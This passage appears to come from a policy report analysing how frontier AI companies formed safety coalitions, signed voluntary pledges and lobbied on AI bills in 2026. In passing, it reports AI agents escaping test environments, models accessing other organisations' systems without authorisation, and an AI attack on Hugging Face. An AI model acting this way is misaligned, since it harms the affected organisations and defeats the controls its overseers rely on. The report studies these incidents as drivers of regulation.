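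The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. In September, Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that a standards body would have to form without relying on the government to lead, according to Business Today. But OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was still calling on the government to set formal safety standards and create a regulatory body, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

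### The planned Standards Authority

On 24 September, The Information reported a plan for a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

SAFA would have four main tasks, according to 李:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
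- defining what companies must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- accrediting auditors.

The third task could matter more than it appears to. Companies have often promised to test for "severe" risks or apply "appropriate" safeguards, and it is hard to tell whether they have broken these promises. If SAFA gave those words agreed meanings, outsiders could check compliance, and a legislator could later copy the definitions. However, the companies would choose the meanings themselves.

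The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with more complex models. Some wanted SAFA to supplement CAISI's tests. Private testing would take nothing away from CAISI at first, but Congress might then feel less need to fund CAISI properly.

The group also had to decide which companies SAFA would cover. The people who described the plan did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Some in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models would have little say in its standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to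 worries about a risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

SAFA does not appear to have launched, since none of the three companies behind it seems to have announced a launch by early December. Reports on its leadership differed. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 named both as candidates, along with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but added that the group had not formally contacted everyone on its list.

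### The White House accord

Five days after the SAFA report, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from those responsible for the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the summer's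 incidents with a clause in which the companies promise to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

The accord is closer to Meta's position than to SAFA's design. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from much the same principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but all four layers operate inside a single company or under a contract with its auditor, and no joint body can inspect a member.

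At first the accord had no timetable. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned the president's science and technology council to study AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

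On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA (2026).

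Reports differ on how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's original report, which described the accord as nonbinding. "Nonbinding" is the better description because the accord has no penalties. But the dates make the accord easier to check, since in January anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor.

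### The Paris and Dumfries House pledges

On 21 September, the European Union and about 20 countries called for international oversight of frontier AI, possibly including a new institution to set standards and verify that companies follow them. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the declaration cited the recent incidents and that neither the United States nor China joined it.

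Some companies signed a related text in Paris on 9 November. The version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories agreed on the need for a "predictable regulatory framework" and promised to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

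Of the three sets of pledges, the Paris text comes closest to accepting a binding rule, because it gives public authorities a role in setting standards and overseeing compliance. The White House accord has no such clause. But the words "or recognized" in the Paris text would allow a government to adopt standards written by a private body such as SAFA. The Paris text also has no penalties, and BetaKit reports that how anyone would enforce it remained unclear.

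The text was still changing when the companies signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), an earlier version, names six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. It calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds verification. Cohere is named in both versions. Two months earlier, its chief executive had accused the large American laboratories of forming a cartel. He had also said that AI needed guardrails and that the dispute was over who would write them, so signing a text that gave governments that role was consistent with his position.

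The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland about two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted them. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse reports that their legal force is unclear. Even if they were binding, principles this general would be hard to enforce, because a court would first have to decide what they required.

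The table shows which companies joined each effort. "Not named" means that a company was missing from a published list that may be incomplete.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA plan | White House accord | Paris declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
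| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No | Not named |

Forum membership does not reliably predict the entries in the other columns. Three of the Forum's six members signed the Paris declaration, and two companies outside the Forum signed the White House accord. Google proposed a federally supervised regulator in June but did not sign the Paris declaration in November. This does not show that Google had changed its mind about regulation, because a company may have many reasons for not signing an international declaration, including objections to particular clauses.

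### Which came first

If the Forum made its members want binding rules, their support for such rules should have grown after they joined, and their positions should have moved closer together. There is some sign that support grew, since Google and Anthropic had been members for almost three years when they made their proposals in June 2026. But Altman had invited regulation in May 2023, two months before the Forum existed, and AI models became far more capable during those three years, which could have changed anyone's mind about regulation.

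The evidence on the second point counts more heavily against the idea. Meta had belonged to the Forum for two years when Zuckerberg opposed a regulator that three other members wanted. Sharing what they knew about risks did not lead the companies to a common position on the year's most important regulatory proposal. The disagreement also counts against a strong version of the forestalling explanation, in which the Forum's members act together to oppose binding rules.

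SAFA's history differs from the usual account of forestalling, in which companies volunteer to avoid a regulator. Public proposals for a supervised body came first, in June and July, and the joint project grew out of one of them. Three companies had asked for a regulator, and they turned to a private body only after the executive order stalled and the government did not provide one.

Part of this account rests on anonymous sources, and people close to the laboratories have an interest in telling reporters that the companies wanted oversight all along. The account of Google's position doesn't depend on those sources, since its FARO paper and Hassabis's plan were public before the order stalled. Amodei had also publicly proposed mandatory testing. There is less evidence of OpenAI's position before September.

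The companies had asked for a regulator that they would fund and help govern, which would be much closer to their interests than an ordinary federal agency. They may have wanted a regulator partly because they expected to get on well with it. Replacing FARO with SAFA would remove the federal supervisor, but FARO's design already included industry funding and seats.

The White House did more than the companies to determine the sequence. It told the three to agree first, which made private standards a condition of further public action. This could help legislation by giving officials a finished standard to adopt, but it could also delay legislation until the companies agree. Even a company that sincerely wanted a law might then help to delay it by taking part. A competitor outside the group that wants no regulator benefits from the delay.

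The agents' escapes from their test environments cannot explain why the companies first proposed a regulator, because both proposals came in June and OpenAI did not disclose the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until July. Anthropic reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. These disclosures probably explain why the work sped up in September, and they clearly influenced what the companies promised. Without them, a White House accord on AI safety would have been less likely to include a clause on hacking by AI models.

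In Maxwell and colleagues' model, an alarming event makes it easier for citizens to organise, and companies respond either by doing more voluntarily or by no longer trying to forestall regulation. The first response fits the autumn of 2026, when companies made three sets of pledges in about ten weeks. But the model doesn't include companies that do more voluntarily and ask for a law at the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

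### Antitrust

The companies disagree about how far antitrust law limits these projects. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver that would let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaching antitrust law. Lehane said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today.

The two companies may have had different agreements in mind. Sharing a test for biological risks does not restrict what anyone sells, and many industries have bodies that write common standards. An agreement to train more slowly is much riskier, and Amodei had just called for a slowdown. Lehane could be right about the work planned for SAFA, and Anthropic could be right about pacing.

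Encouragement from the White House would not make the three laboratories immune from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, a case about companies that had propped up petrol prices, that informal approval by officials gave them no immunity. A waiver from the Justice Department would offer more protection, since the department would be unlikely to sue over conduct it had approved. But competitors and state attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, and the department cannot waive their claims. A company that the laboratories left out of SAFA, or that had to pay for audits under standards it had no part in writing, might well consider suing.

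Only Congress can fully protect safety coalitions from antitrust liability. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption, which could bar antitrust suits by private plaintiffs as well as the government. Without conditions, it would shield a body such as SAFA without placing it under federal supervision. Congress could avoid this by limiting the exemption to companies that accept independent audits, publish the results and let other developers join on equal terms.

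### Whether the accord displaces law

Critics of the White House accord think it gives the public the appearance of safeguards instead of enforceable ones. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing when the consequences of failures are growing, according to the Associated Press. The AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. If so, the accord required little change from them, and Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that kind of pledge when a law is unlikely.

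The strongest support for the critics comes from statements by House Speaker Mike Johnson. Announcing the accord beside the president, he described it as a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". He also told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's ideas for legislation obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord a stopgap for a federal law that the president opposes and Congress is deadlocked over.

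Johnson's remarks show that a legislative leader was content with a voluntary scheme, but not that the scheme changed his mind. He blamed the lack of a law on technical change and disagreement, both of which existed before the accord. Trump had promised on the morning of the signing that the government would not support guardrails. To show that the accord displaced a law, critics would need to find legislators who were ready to vote for one but held back because of the accord.

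The accord's defenders can cite its final lines, where the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies did. NDTV Profit suggests that the next debate will be over whether self-policing can become law, and that unanswered questions about auditors will shape it.

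The clause is weaker than it sounds, because "may" commits nobody and "these steps" refers to the four layers of control that the companies chose for themselves. A law that copied the accord would bind careless developers as well as careful ones, which would be a gain. But unless Congress added to it, each company could still hire its own auditor and decide what the auditor should look for. Companies that already had the four layers would find such a law easy to obey and would have good reason to prefer it to a stricter one.

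The first evidence on these arguments should arrive soon. The companies' last deadline is 31 January 2027, and the task force's 120 days end about two weeks later, early in a new Congress under Democratic leadership. If the companies have hired credible auditors by then, supporters of a law can argue that the duties are practical enough to impose on everyone, while opponents can argue that a law is no longer needed. Missed deadlines would weaken the case for waiting, especially since the companies agreed to the dates themselves.

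## How coalition members lobby on AI bills

A company's position on a named bill is easier to check than its signature on a pledge, because a bill has a fixed text, opponents and sometimes a vote. The Frontier Model Forum takes few positions of its own. Its *Publications* page lists one appearance before a House subcommittee and five public comments, all sent to federal bodies on subjects such as test standards and biological risks. None is a comment on a named bill. The page also has no announcement of a new member since May 2024, so the Forum still has the same six members.

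The Forum could still affect its members' lobbying through its board. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the board includes Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs help decide what their employers tell legislators, so if regular contact over safety made companies lobby alike, it would most likely happen through them.

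### What each measure requires

- **California's SB 1047** would have put duties on developers, on companies that rent out computing power and even on auditors. It would also have made developers able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- **California's SB 53**, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.
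- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from January 2028. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- **The EU AI Act** binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. Its **Code of Practice**, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply.
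- **Federal preemption** has come in several versions. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped state AI laws for ten years without creating any federal duties in their place.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require developers of frontier models to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for defiance.

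Legislators and companies have disagreed over audits more than over any other duty in the state laws. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of those laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. Under both laws, developers now only have to disclose whether they use outside auditors. Illinois was the first state to keep an audit requirement.

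A company's position on audits is therefore better evidence than its position on safety frameworks, which most large developers were already publishing. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules. But Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that auditors under the bill will check only whether a developer follows its own framework. A company could follow a weak plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model, he told WTOP (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

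### Where the companies stood

The first six companies in the table are members of the Forum, and the other four are not. An empty cell means the company's position is unknown, though the company may well have had one.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code | Federal preemption | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | | | | | Signed | | |
| Anthropic | Hedged support | Endorsed | Welcomed at signing | Supported | Signed | Only if federal law is at least as strict | |
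| Google | Objected | | | | Signed | Criticised state rules (2025) | |
| Meta | Objected | | | | Refused | Criticised state rules (2025) | |
| Microsoft | | | | | Signed | | |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Concerns (2025), then asked to strengthen it (2026) | Welcomed at signing | Endorsed | Signed | In favour | Backs audits, not the whole bill |
| xAI | Musk backed it | | | | Safety chapter only | | |
| Nvidia | | | | | | In favour | |
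| Cohere | | | | | Signed | | |
| Mistral | | | | | Signed | | |

Anthropic and OpenAI account for half of the known positions, which may make the Forum look more favourable to regulation than it is. Amazon and Microsoft have a known position on only one of the seven measures. Large companies with many products often leave lobbying on contested bills to their trade associations, so a company with no known position on a bill could as easily oppose it as be indifferent to it.

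The clearest support for SB 1047, the strictest bill, came from outside the Forum. Elon Musk wrote in August 2024 that California should probably pass it. OpenAI opposed it, and Google and Meta objected to it in letters. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain of this. The AI Now Institute's *recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes this as wavering from a company that presents itself as responsive to safety. The hedging mattered because Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, and Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had given him only qualified support to cite.

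Signatures on the EU Code are weaker evidence of support for regulation than they may seem, because the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign, and signing makes it easier to show compliance. Mistral's chief executive joined an open letter in July 2025 asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years, and Mistral signed the Code soon afterwards. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty for developers. The Act still applies to Meta, and CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

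### How OpenAI changed its position

In August 2024 OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate the risks that SB 1047 addressed. A year later it wrote to Governor Newsom, asking him to harmonise state rules with federal and international ones and warning against fragmented regulation. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the company still preferred federal leadership but thought Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315. On 22 August 2026 it said it supported SB 53 and asked California to strengthen it.

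News reports described the August statement as a reversal. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) said OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dated that opposition to 2024. But SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and the date fits SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* noted that OpenAI's 2025 letter did not mention SB 53 by name and called the shift a change of emphasis. That description is closer to the record, although Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) listed OpenAI among the companies with concerns about the bill.

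OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier, fits that description and explains the content of the request. It can't explain why OpenAI had already become more supportive of state laws in April and May. OpenAI says it did so because Congress had not produced a federal framework and compatible state laws could become the basis for one. It calls this approach "reverse federalism".

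The new position also suited OpenAI. Three similar laws are much cheaper to obey than fifty different ones. OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI had also extended its own monitoring before it asked California for stricter monitoring rules, so the amendment would mainly have required competitors to catch up. The theory predicts that a company will seek this kind of law once it bears a cost that its competitors avoid.

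About a month after it endorsed SB 315, OpenAI published a federal blueprint that still asks Congress to override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specifies this preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. If Congress passed only the parts that are ready, companies would be released from their state duties before any federal ones could work.

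### How Anthropic's demands grew

Anthropic has consistently wanted some regulation, but what it asks for has become much stricter. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 Amodei criticized the moratorium in those words and proposed a federal transparency standard that would require companies to publish how they test their models. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and argued that a law would stop them from withdrawing the information later. CSIS counts Anthropic's framework for legislators among the lightest of the nine it compared, and was surprised that it included no security measures.

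By June 2026 Anthropic wanted a federal agency, modelled on the one that certifies aircraft, to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves models. He proposed three steps:

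1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

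Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. Companies outside the Forum could observe both developments, so his reasons do not depend on anything members learned from one another.

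In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wrote that because passing laws takes time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel. He therefore treats collaboration as a complement to law, but a legislator who thinks the companies are already handling the problem may treat it as a substitute.

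Competitors were quicker to agree with Dario Amodei than to make commitments of their own. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Musk replied "Dario is right" but proposed no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither man fully endorsed Amodei's plan. President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world as a "hoax".

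In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements a law should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a rule tying the pace of development to safety. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it.

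Anthropic does not yet do everything it wants the law to require. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days in the proposal. If only one company observes a long delay, its competitors have time to overtake it, so this gap is what one would expect if Anthropic would make a large sacrifice only when everyone else does too. It has made some sacrifices alone. It postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*, cites a CNBC report that the company's shares rose about 9% that day, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt it much.

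Critics think the proposals serve Anthropic, and a leading company might well want everyone to slow down. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Signatories of the "MisAnthropic Statement", issued in November, accused the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

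Two details of the November proposal count against the critics. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden start-ups building weaker models. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. A company that wanted regulation mainly as protection from lawsuits would have asked for compliance to shield it from liability. The proposal could still hurt Anthropic's closest competitors, but a wait triggered by a large gain in capability would first delay whichever company is ahead.

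A company also gives up less when it endorses a bill that binds somebody else. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei urged Congress to pass three bills, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, by attaching them to the annual defence bill. All three concern exports of chips or chip-making equipment. Chip makers would bear most of the cost, and Anthropic would gain if Chinese competitors had less computing power. His support may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's willingness to be bound itself.

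### What a public authority could compel

In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared close to agreement on AI regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single US-led body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. The companies' policy papers are easiest to compare by what each would let a public authority force a developer to do. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' papers on this and related points.

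| Company | Could an authority stop a model? | What else developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, before release and, since November, during training or internal use | Face assessors who may be assigned at random; report stolen model weights within 15 days |
| Microsoft | Yes, by refusing a licence to deploy the model | License data centres used for training; give advance notice of large training runs |
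| Google | No general power to block; developers certify themselves | Undergo yearly audits, at first of whether they followed their own process |
| OpenAI | Not addressed | Undergo audits, publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| Meta | No, it rejects review before release | Give government partly trained models and technical staff during training |

Microsoft's entry is the most misleading because its licensing plan, though nearly as strict as Anthropic's, dates from 2023. At that time OpenAI was also calling for licences, and no legislature was close to creating them. A company that still held that view in 2026 had several bills it could support. The paper places Microsoft on the second step of the scale of support described earlier, and none of the company's known actions since then justify a higher place.

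Under the industry-funded regulator that Google proposed in June, a developer would itself certify that a significantly more capable model met the standards before releasing it. An authority could presumably punish a false certification, but only after the model was in use. Anthropic's proposed agency could act before then. Punishment afterwards may be enough for harms that a company can repair or pay for, but it is poor protection against the catastrophic risks that both companies give as the reason for having a regulator.

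OpenAI's silence on halting releases is harder to interpret. Pielemeier and colleagues found that its agenda would make the federal centre CAISI the main testing body, but does not say whether CAISI could act on a bad result. In describing Altman's July plan, Constantin included OpenAI among the companies that wanted a body able to restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. OpenAI may not have decided, or it may prefer to negotiate the point later. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", but this position is compatible with very weak rules.

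In an essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". He does not mention external audits. Meta signed the White House accord, which requires each company to hire an external auditor, so it evidently accepts audits that it arranges itself. It objects to an authority that could hold back a model based on those audits.

### The next test, in California and Congress

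California is likely to force companies to say more. On 18 November 2026, Newsom's office released a report calling for state powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and for independent monitors inside AI labs. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with legislators from January to carry it out. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June, had found that shutdown powers no longer had significant support, so opinion had shifted within five months.

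The California report proposes much of what Amodei requested twelve days later, and he also wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose a bill that closely followed the report. In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, but only on monitoring and cybersecurity, and the report goes well beyond both. If OpenAI supported the shutdown clause, it would be accepting a version of one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the bill it fought in 2024.

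In Congress, the FRONTIER Act has drawn less public commitment than its importance would suggest. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI had already accepted these duties in Illinois, but only Anthropic has published a plan that clearly goes as far as a power to suspend a company's development.

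The act also complicates any endorsement of a state law. Representative Lori Trahan's office said the act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company could therefore endorse SB 315 in May and support its federal replacement in July without contradicting itself, provided the federal duties were at least as strict. Trahan's revision of 19 November adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and would let stricter state laws stand, so companies that supported the earlier version mainly for its preemption now have less reason to support the act.

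### Lobbying budgets and political committees

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to federal filings, more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent together. OpenAI spent about $3 million, up from $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic also spent about $3 million, up from $720,000. These totals cover every issue a company lobbies on, including privacy, children's safety, taxes and chips. Meta would match Anthropic's total by spending a ninth of its lobbying budget on frontier AI.

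Political committees are easier to read because they have declared aims:

- **Leading the Future** began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.
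- **Public First Action** supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes preemption that puts no real standard in place of state laws. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.
- **Meta's own committees**, one for California and one for other states, support state candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Meta has committed tens of millions of dollars to them.

Members of the Forum and their executives are thus funding opposite sides of the same elections. Anthropic's gift is more than six times its 2025 lobbying budget, making it one of the most expensive things any member has done to support regulation. It is still less direct than spending on a specific bill, since a candidate who takes the money may later vote against the rule Anthropic wants.

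Brockman donates to the committee in his own name, and OpenAI has kept its distance from it. But a legislator who saw OpenAI welcome the RAISE Act and Brockman, its president, help pay for a campaign against the act's sponsor might reasonably discount the company's endorsement. Politicians thinking of sponsoring a similar bill have to consider both the endorsement and the campaign.

### Trade associations and rival coalitions

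OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, but the industry association TechNet objected to the audit clause. Its representative told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. OpenAI, by contrast, says that every state law should require independent audits. TechNet's objection had some merit, because there was no agreed way to audit a safety framework. Developers have until the audits start in 2028 to produce standards, and a safety coalition could do this work.

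Trade associations sometimes support binding rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June 2026 federal draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, were among the groups that scrutinised its preemption clause. The draft's heaviest duties applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue that had trained a frontier model. Most software companies have not trained one, so they would have gained uniform rules across the states without the main obligations, which would have fallen on a handful of laboratories.

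A coalition can also share safety work while campaigning against restrictions. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to investigate the attack after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. The alliance's founders share open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that they include Microsoft and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

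The alliance asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and argued that blanket restrictions would weaken defenders, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. Its members learned about safety by working together, and what they learned gave them an argument against one kind of rule. The effect of shared knowledge on lobbying therefore depends largely on which companies share it and what they sell. Microsoft belongs to both this alliance and the Forum.

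Businesses that use AI are organising too. JPMorgan Chase, General Motors, Pfizer and four other companies launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November. Mills (2026), in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*, reports that its members want developers to tell customers about incidents, and worry about what happens to critical systems if a model is abruptly shut down. They could side with the laboratories against shutdown powers but oppose them on disclosure.

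### Members compared with outsiders

Forum members disagree with each other at least as much as with outsiders. Anthropic wants an authority that can block a dangerous model, while Meta opposes any authority that could delay a release. Outside the Forum, Musk endorsed the strictest state bill on the list, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Meta's position on preemption is closer to Nvidia's than to that of Anthropic, its fellow member.

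The EU Code is the only measure on which nearly all the companies have a known position. Excluding Nvidia, five of six Forum members and two of three outsiders signed the whole Code. If the seven signatures had fallen at random among the nine companies, at least five members would have signed in 21 of the 36 possible arrangements. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the Forum 58% of the time.

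If all six members had signed and all three outsiders had refused, most statisticians would count that as good evidence of a real difference, because the split would occur by chance only once in 84 tries. But it wouldn't show that the Forum caused the difference, since the Forum admits only companies that already acknowledge the risks and have a process for managing them. The nine companies also aren't independent of each other. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so two companies' positions may reflect one set of interests.

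Changes over time offer slightly better evidence. OpenAI was a member of the Forum when it opposed SB 1047, when it asked Newsom for harmonised rules and when it endorsed SB 315. Because its membership stayed the same, something else must explain at least the timing of the change. Congress's inaction and the Hugging Face attack are the obvious candidates. The Forum might have had a gradual effect by making its members' policy staff more comfortable with outside scrutiny, but Meta's director of AI policy has sat on the same board, and Meta's position has changed little.

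## Interview and document studies of AI companies' influence on policy

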